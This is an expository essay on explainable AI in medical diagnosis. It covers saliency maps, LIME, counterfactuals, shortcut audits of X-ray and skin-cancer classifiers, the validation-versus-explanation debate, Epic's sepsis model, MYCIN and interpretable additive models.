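LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the black box with a simple model, called a local surrogate model, that has to be accurate only for cases close to one patient. In the invented example from earlier, a man's pneumonia score depended on a metal marker in the corner of his X-ray. LIME would divide the X-ray into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and make, say, several hundred copies with different patches blanked out. It would run the black box on each copy and fit a weighted sum that uses the presence or absence of each patch to predict the score. Copies closest to the original count most in the fit. If the score falls whenever the marker is missing, the marker gets a large weight and the cloudy area in the lung gets almost none.

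Because LIME needs only the model's outputs, it works on a product whose weights are secret. But according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, its results can depend on the settings, and it can require a lot of computing.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

If the sepsis model above sends alerts at 30 percent, its alert for the patient with both findings has two obvious counterfactual explanations. Normal lactate alone would have prevented it, and so would normal blood pressure. A program that shows only one of these explanations may lead the doctor to think the other finding didn't matter. A careless search for counterfactuals can also suggest changes that no patient could make, such as being ten years younger. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* therefore calls for counterfactuals that are consistent with physiology and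 for checks that they are feasible and faithful to the original model.

For images, a second network generates the counterfactual. This network is often a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step while the classifier guides it toward the desired output. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell such pictures from real ones. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents a similar tool for cancer slides. Realistic pictures are easier for doctors to interpret, but a picture explains the classifier only if the changes in it are the ones that altered the output.

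Retrieval of similar cases uses real images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and software displays the past images whose lists are closest to the new one's, along with their diagnoses. *MiMICRI*, which deals with heart images, describes the basic form as showing a similar sample from the training data. If the search uses the diagnostic model's own internal numbers, the results indicate which images that model represents as similar. If it uses a different network, the results may be helpful for comparison but have played no part in the diagnosis. Even when the numbers come from the diagnostic model, two X-rays may have similar lists because they came from the same scanner.

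### Written rationales

Language models that accept images can give reasons for a diagnosis in words. The model writes its text a fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from the image, the question and everything it has already written, so its reasons can influence the diagnosis only if it writes them first. Whichever order it uses, the reasons may not match the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

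Rationales are attractive because they use the language of a radiology report. A radiologist can check "opacity in the right lower lobe" against the image. She can also ask a follow-up question about it, which a heat map doesn't allow. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends judging rationales separately for clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the patient's data, and faithfulness, since a rationale can do well on one and badly on another.

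### How audits found data shortcuts

The best evidence for post-hoc explanation comes from researchers who used it to look for faults in models. In an early example from outside medicine, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It got only 82 percent right in a later test, and heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy was 90 percent on a more balanced test.

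In medicine, the standard example is the rebuilt CheXNet, whose accuracy depended partly on recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital and made heat maps of its answers. On individual images, the maps highlighted the metal token in the corner. Cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem, because in 100 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an average of 36 of the 49 cells in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

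These maps explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. An experiment that used no explanations showed that the pneumonia model would exploit differences between the hospitals. The team put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Pneumonia was equally common overall in all five sets, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

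| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network seemed to perform at the hospitals it was trained on, but it performed best in Indiana when the training data had no such link. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

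### The COVID-19 audit

Explanations played a larger part in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021). Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had generally taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and their negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. On X-rays from Valencia in Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance, and simpler networks did no better.

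To find the cause, the team made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a method that blends reference images step by step into the patient's X-ray and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the side markers and image borders too.

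This audit is convincing because the researchers tested the clues by editing images. When they swapped the side markers in a pair of X-rays, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. In a negative X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700.

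DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. For example, their networks could infer a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a network could score well on the external test by recognising men. This is a fair objection to relying on a single external test, although the external test first revealed the problem here. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), COVID-Net, one of the published models the team had criticised, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

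Other methods find shortcuts without explaining a model. DeGrave reports that researchers who compared groups of patients found that networks for detecting collapsed lungs depended on chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Others marked patients' skin with surgical ink and saw a skin cancer system's output change. Researchers can also check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to a particular shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that flags X-rays for manual review. Such checks take less work than an audit, but a targeted test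 finds only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for.

### The dermatology audit

Heat maps work poorly for skin cancer because they can show that a mole affected the output, but not whether its colour, border or texture did. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used generated counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

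For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on 20,260 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and another on 889 ordinary photographs. From each picture, a generator made two close copies, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. The team trained the generators to change only features that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They described every difference they saw in their own words, so the audit could reveal features that nobody had listed in advance.

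The most frequent difference for all five classifiers was how dark the lesion was. Dermatologists treat darker pigment as a warning sign, and four of the classifiers consistently did the same. The fifth, ModelDerm, associated it with benign lesions in dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on. The classifiers also responded to features with little or no medical relevance, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole image was. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the senior author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin.

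The effect of the pink tint was the easiest of these findings to verify, because software can change a picture's colour alone. When the team made all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures pinker, the classifier DeepDerm lowered its estimates of malignancy by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the app Scanoma raised its estimates. Both results matched the dermatologists' notes. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter the answer someone gets about a mole.

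In ordinary photographs, every classifier's malignant outputs were associated with darker skin around the lesion. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit does not establish that the classifiers treat dark-skinned patients differently, but DeGrave and colleagues consider reliance on either one worrying. The audit was also limited because the dermatologists could report only differences that people can see, and several developers refused to share their models.

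### Readable features inside the network

More recent work examines the network's internal numbers directly. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network like the ones Wesp and colleagues trained on two image models. Its first half produces the list of features, and its second half uses them to approximate the model's internal numbers. Training rewards a close approximation and keeps the number of active features small, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing.

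In the best case, the rebuilt numbers accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the originals. Ten features were enough to keep up to 87.8 percent of the performance on later tasks. Ten numbers are few enough for a person to read, unlike millions of weights, but using only ten loses about an eighth of the performance even at best.

Other teams are applying the technique to models for particular specialties. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses it on a language model for radiology. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses it on pathology models and aims to find features that remain stable when the slides come from a different source. The technique could be very useful for audits. If a feature represented the metal token, a developer could set it to zero and see at once whether the pneumonia predictions changed, without editing any X-rays.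 For now, it is mainly a research tool, and a clinician would get little from a list of active features.

### Developers with a dataset and clinicians with one patient

All these successes came from people who had many images and time to experiment. They use explanations as a source of hypotheses. A misleading heat map wastes some of a developer's work, but she can find the error by swapping the markers or shifting the colours in the images. A clinician at the bedside cannot retrain the network and has no edited X-rays to test the map with.

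The number of explanations examined also matters. Joseph Janizek, who helped lead the COVID-19 audit, told the Allen School that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". Some of his team's saliency maps did highlight the lungs, and a doctor who saw only one of those would have found nothing wrong, even though the model owed most of its performance to shortcuts. According to DeGrave, groups that developed COVID-19 detectors had published between one and three saliency maps each.

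A clinician can still learn something from an odd explanation. If the red area of the map lies over a marker in the corner of the image, she has good reason to disregard the score and report the fault. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that clinicians are well placed to notice such problems. A sensible-looking map deserves much less weight, because it may not reflect how the model reached its score or how the model usually behaves. Only trials with clinicians can show whether these maps improve decisions overall.

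Clinicians can also receive the results of an audit in a simpler form. A dermatologist whose software is sensitive to pink light needs instructions to photograph moles in neutral light and a warning that the software performed poorly on a test set with a wide range of skin tones, rather than a heat map for each mole.

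## The case for validating models instead of explaining them

If a tested list of a model's weaknesses helps clinicians more than a heat map for every patient, hospitals could focus on testing and drop the heat maps. Several computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers took roughly this position between 2019 and 2021. They saw some use for explanations in research and auditing, but opposed requiring them before a model could be used in care.

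### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to provide the benefits people expect from explanations: staff trust in the model, a visible decision process and possibly less bias. They caution against requiring explanations because rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to pursue the same goals.

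The argument depends on the claim about individual patients. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning behind this claim, which is that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and so fall back on intuition. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations for audits instead and said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

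Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, where a highlighted area may look like a kidney to the doctor but represent something else in the model. In a health record, each variable has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that glucose raised a score can consider whether that makes sense. This answers only part of the objection, because the explanation may still be plausible without being faithful to the model.

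### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a mood stabiliser, remains uncertain after decades of use. Medicine accepts such drugs because experience and trials show that they help. Defenders of validation want medicine to accept opaque models for the same reason.

They add that relying on convincing explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to refute that theory. Such cases show that a treatment needs testing even when the theory behind it is plausible, but they don't show that tested treatments are better left unexplained.

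Doctors are not transparent either. A doctor who adapts a treatment for an elderly patient with several diseases often relies on associations she cannot fully state, and people can justify a decision afterwards with reasons that played no part in it. But a colleague can question the doctor and point out a fact she overlooked, which is harder to do with a model that gives only a score.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, compare medical AI to a "credence good", something people use because they trust whoever vouches for it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts scrutinise it. Regulators ought to vet AI this way too, but as Babic and colleagues point out, the FDA had by then cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, usually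 without requiring a clinical trial.

Cinà and colleagues think X-ray machines are a better comparison than drugs. Only specialists may operate them, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. A lithium tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a model can change with each update and depends on how each hospital records its data. Defenders of validation can answer that hospitals should test the software again after every change, but the work of validation would then continue for as long as they use it.

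### False understanding

Babic and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanations do harm. They mean explanations produced by a second algorithm that, like LIME, imitates the black box with a simpler function. The reasons in these explanations may not be the ones behind the black box's output, so a doctor who reads them may believe she understands the model when she does not, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding".

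If a model contributes to a death, an unfaithful explanation could also lead investigators to look for the error in the wrong place. If regulators approved only models that a simple function can imitate well, they might exclude the most accurate models for tasks such as reading scans.

The argument is weaker against a direct experiment, such as covering part of an X-ray and running the model again, because this involves no second function. Experiments are needed to measure how often explanations mislead doctors in practice.

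Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a model's predictions of kidney damage determine who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question whether using a second algorithm to explain the first can justify trust. Suppose the second algorithm reports that a skin cancer model relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. A doctor needs a reason to believe that report, and the second algorithm may be as opaque to her as the model. A third algorithm to explain the second would raise the same problem.

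Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. A hospital could trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses on this basis without following its calculations. The evidence of reliability would come from four places:

- comparison with known solutions and experimental data;
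- checks that a result does not merely reflect the way the developers built the model;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- the judgment of experts.

Durán and Jongsma then suggest adding transparency, which they call necessary but not sufficient, to this evidence. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that several commentators questioned the theory's merits as an alternative to transparency.

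*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) argues that there are still reasons for fear, and that a reliable algorithm can justify a belief without settling which action is justified. In the paper's example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and claim to be putting safety first.

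One reason to want an explanation is that a clinician has to answer for her decision, whether or not the law requires her to explain it. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they do not fully understand, and that patients need an explanation of the treatment options more than of the algorithm. Relying on an unexplained model works well when the patient's symptoms support its alert, because the doctor can cite the symptoms. But when the alert contradicts everything she can see, her only reason to follow it is the model's track record.

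### What validation would have to include

A good result on old records from the developer's own hospital is only a start. Validation should also include:

- external validation at several hospitals, with separate results for groups such as women, older people and patients with other diseases;
- a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores;
- a prospective trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the model, since an accurate alert does no good if staff ignore it;
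- monitoring after release, with a plan for switching the model off.

Approval should then cover only the uses that the developer has tested, as it does for drugs. Testing currently falls well short of what this would require. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that only a few studies had tested their models on data from other institutions.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that whether a tool also needs explanations depends on its use. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often recruit unrepresentative patients, so developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, similarly treats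 a model's accuracy, the faithfulness of its explanations and its benefit to patients as separate properties that each need evaluation.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUC of 0.63 in a 2021 paper.

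In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. The company had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health agencies and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted.

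Epic's sepsis model sent alerts for 18 percent of stays, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. But it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic said in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that hospitals might otherwise have missed them. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients.

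*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Epic's sepsis model was useful before doctors suspected sepsis. Its accuracy was 62 percent when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. With only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than a coin toss. The researchers suspect that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients.

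This case supports both validation and readable models. The first version of the sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables, so it was a black box more because it was proprietary than because it was complex. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists that version's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible causes of its poor performance. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the variables might have objected before the model issued any alerts, although only a test could show how badly it performed.

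Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems between 2023 and 2025 and compared the two versions at thresholds where each caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Version and test | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
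|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. Wong and colleagues did not aim to measure whether the new version saves lives. Validation protects patients only if hospitals act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

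### When hospitals change

A model can also get worse after it passes its tests. In April 2020, within about a month of its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the Epic alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* suggests that the new mix of patients may have reduced the model's accuracy, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. Monitoring is meant to catch such problems, and the nurses noticed this one without any explanation of the scores.

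Monitoring is hard because an alert can change the data used to judge it. Researchers usually count a patient as having sepsis partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can look correct as a result. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version was introduced, which is some reassurance.

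### Whether this patient is an exception

A nurse cannot tell from a model's average accuracy whether it is right about her patient. Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 patients, ten of whom take steroids. It could be right about 88 of the 90 who don't take steroids but only seven of the ten who do. Separate results for steroid users would reveal this, but only if someone thought to calculate them. A group may also be too small to give reliable results. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the underlying rate of sepsis, but only 32 of the patients with sepsis at Michigan were Asian.

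Even the overall figure depends on which patients researchers include. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the second version of Epic's model during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. The overall AUC was probably higher in large part because the model could distinguish these patients from sicker ones.

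Uncertainty estimates are a partial answer. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20 percent risk will have the condition. Dutta and colleagues warn that Epic's scores do not work this way. Even a calibrated score describes the group of patients who share it, and the model may work badly for some of them.

Abstention goes further, because the model gives no answer when it cannot support one. COMPOSER withholds its score when a patient does not resemble its stored examples. Epic's second version has a cruder limit. Its developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At the four health systems, this left between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases without a reliable score before sepsis began, so staff had to recognise those cases themselves. Abstention also misses some exceptions. A steroid user whose heart rate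 and white cell count look like those of a typical sepsis patient would pass COMPOSER's check and get a confident score.

### Which of the six needs validation meets

Validation is the best way to meet the third need, knowing how sure a model is and where it fails, because error rates come only from comparing its outputs with what happened to patients. It partly meets the sixth, accounting for a decision. A doctor who waited before giving antibiotics after an alert can point out that four in five such alerts are false, though she can't say what triggered this one. Known error rates also help her decide when to override an alert, but they don't let her correct the model.

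The fourth need is to know what staff should do after an alert and what would change the model's answer. A trial can show the first. For the second, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users run the model again with different inputs. The nurse whose patient takes prednisone could enter a normal white cell count and see how far the score falls. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, and it is faithful for the inputs tried because the answer comes from the model itself.

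Validation alone does not meet the first two needs. It does not identify the findings behind a particular score, so the nurse has nothing to check against the patient. Rerunning the model with a changed input would help here too. If she removed a colleague's order for blood cultures and the score fell sharply, she would know that the alert had mostly reflected the colleague's suspicion. But she would first have to suspect that the order was driving the score, because she could not test all 40 variables at the bedside.

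## The case for models that can be read in full

With an interpretable model, the nurse whose patient takes prednisone could find out what had driven the sepsis score just by reading the calculation. Supporters of interpretable models want hospitals to use only these models for high-stakes decisions. Readable medical programs existed long before deep learning, and the best known produced very good explanations but was never used routinely.

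### MYCIN

In 1972 a group at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules, which the programmers had worked out with specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give Rule 009 as an example. In plain English it reads:

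*If the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria.*

A laboratory can check both conditions with a dye and a microscope. Neisseria is a group of bacteria that includes a common cause of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the experts would believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. If the conditions were themselves uncertain, the program reduced the factor in proportion. When two rules supported the same conclusion, with factors a and b, it combined them like this:

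combined factor = a + b × (1 − a)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removes half of the doubt the first left, so the total can approach 1 but never pass it. The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, so if both respond to the same underlying sign, the program counts that sign twice.

MYCIN collected facts by asking questions, and a doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to use. The program had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection had also started outside the hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged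 to a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the next rule, which would use the family to identify the organism.

HOW worked in the opposite direction. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program cited another rule and its certainty factors. To the same question about the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

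These explanations were faithful because the program recorded every rule it tried and built its answers from that record. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion by finding the condition that blocked the relevant rules. A list of "top reasons" on a sepsis alert provides neither a record of the reasoning nor an explanation of why a conclusion was not reached.

### Why good advice and good explanations were not enough

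MYCIN's advice was good for its time. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists judged the antibiotics that MYCIN and nine human prescribers had chosen for ten cases of meningitis, without knowing who had chosen what. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five faculty specialists among the prescribers. Ten cases are too few to show that the program was better than the faculty, and the low scores overall suggest that the judges disagreed about what good treatment was. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, the program had to consider a patient's allergies and response to earlier treatment as well as name the microbe.

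In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they would demand of a program that gave advice. Their top demand was that it be able to explain that advice. Earlier surveys had found physicians supportive of medical computing, though one from 1979 noted that they might be reluctant to use it in practice.

Yet hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, because of problems that better explanations would not have solved. Few hospitals kept patient records on computers, so a doctor had to type in every fact, and a consultation could take half an hour or more. The program covered only a few kinds of infection, and someone would have had to keep revising its rules as drugs and bacteria changed.

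William Clancey, a member of the team, found a weakness in the explanations too. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that a few months after joining, he wrote an essay asking why the rule about the antibiotic tetracycline was so hard to understand. The rule excluded the drug for young children without giving the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A doctor who knows this might accept stained teeth to save a child's life if no other drug would work, but a doctor who has only the rule cannot tell whether an exception is safe.

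In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that such rules condense deeper models of disease, and that only those models can justify them. Some rules also contained conditions that had nothing to do with medicine. One rule about alcoholism applied only if the patient was at least 17, so that the program would not ask whether a young child drank, but this condition looked the same as the medical ones. WHY could therefore show which rule the program was using, but not the justification for that rule.

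### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

By the late 2010s, most research on explanation was about black boxes. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this focus was a mistake. The paper, published in a journal in 2019, is still the standard statement of the case for interpretable models.

Its central argument concerns explanations that imitate a black box with a simpler model. A perfect imitation would be a readable model that did the same job, so nobody would need the black box. If the black box is still needed, the imitation must be wrong about it for some patients. An imitation that agrees with the black box for 90 percent of patients is wrong about it for the other 10 percent, and the doctor does not know which patients those are.

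A simple model that imitates a black box may reach its answers in a different way, even if the answers are always the same. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists built a simple model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't.

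Rudin also objects to saliency maps, which can look much the same whichever answer they are meant to explain. In one of her illustrations, the maps explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute look essentially the same.

Two of her objections are more practical. First, a doctor often knows something that is missing from the data, such as that the patient takes steroids, and with a black box the doctor cannot tell whether the score already reflects it or how far to adjust the score for it. Second, complicated models are more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, so if clerks get 1 percent of them wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. This matters less for a model like COMPOSER, which takes its data directly from the patient's record, although records contain errors too.

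These arguments would not persuade a hospital to give up a black box that saved more lives, but Rudin argues that hospitals rarely face that choice. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. Researchers have since tested her claim by directly comparing the accuracy of interpretable and black-box models.

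Her explanation of why simple models can compete is based on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to the best. Medical datasets are limited and noisy, so many different models may fit them about equally well. Very different methods often reach similar accuracy, which suggests that the set is often large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to read.

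Rudin presents this as a conjecture. A large set makes a simple model likely but does not guarantee one, and finding it can be very difficult. The argument is also weaker for scans. A score that adds up a few clinical variables is readable, but the same sum over a few pixels would be meaningless.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. It would take little effort and would settle many arguments about how much accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing an interpretable model. She expects companies to resist, because it is hard to charge for a formula that fits on a card.

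She acknowledges that her position has limits. In an interview with AIhub, she said that a black box is good enough where a person can check and correct the result, as when software outlines the organs on a scan. She also said that researchers do not yet know what interpretability would mean for large language models.

### Additive models and the asthma case

The best-known evidence for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods the researchers tried. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the team decided against using them on patients.

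One of the other methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

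The model was meant to help doctors decide which patients to admit. If it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, doctors might send them home without the intensive care that had made their risk look low. Doctors needed to know how patients would fare without the usual treatment, but the data came from patients who had received it.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to repair that, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about the faults they had not found. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have known. So the team chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the team could correct this by changing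 one weight.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalised additive model. Where logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, an additive model gives it a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of death and x₁ to xₙ are the patient's findings. Each function f is a curve that a doctor can view on a graph, with the finding's value on the horizontal axis and the points it adds or subtracts on the vertical axis. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. The team also included some terms that depend on two findings, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and displayed them as coloured grids.

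For a baseline risk of about 10 percent, β₀ is about −2.2. An age of 86 adds 0.35 points, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and average in every other respect, has a total of at least −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30 percent. The doctor can see how many points the fever added.

The team trained the pneumonia model on 9,847 patients, using 46 variables and ten pairs of those variables. Its asthma graph repeated the old mistake of showing a lower risk with asthma than without. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph averages zero across all patients, so deleting one does not change the average score.

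The other graphs revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart rate graph had a strange shape, and the researchers found that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. The curve for age jumped at 67, which might reflect changes in insurance or habits after retirement rather than anything biological.

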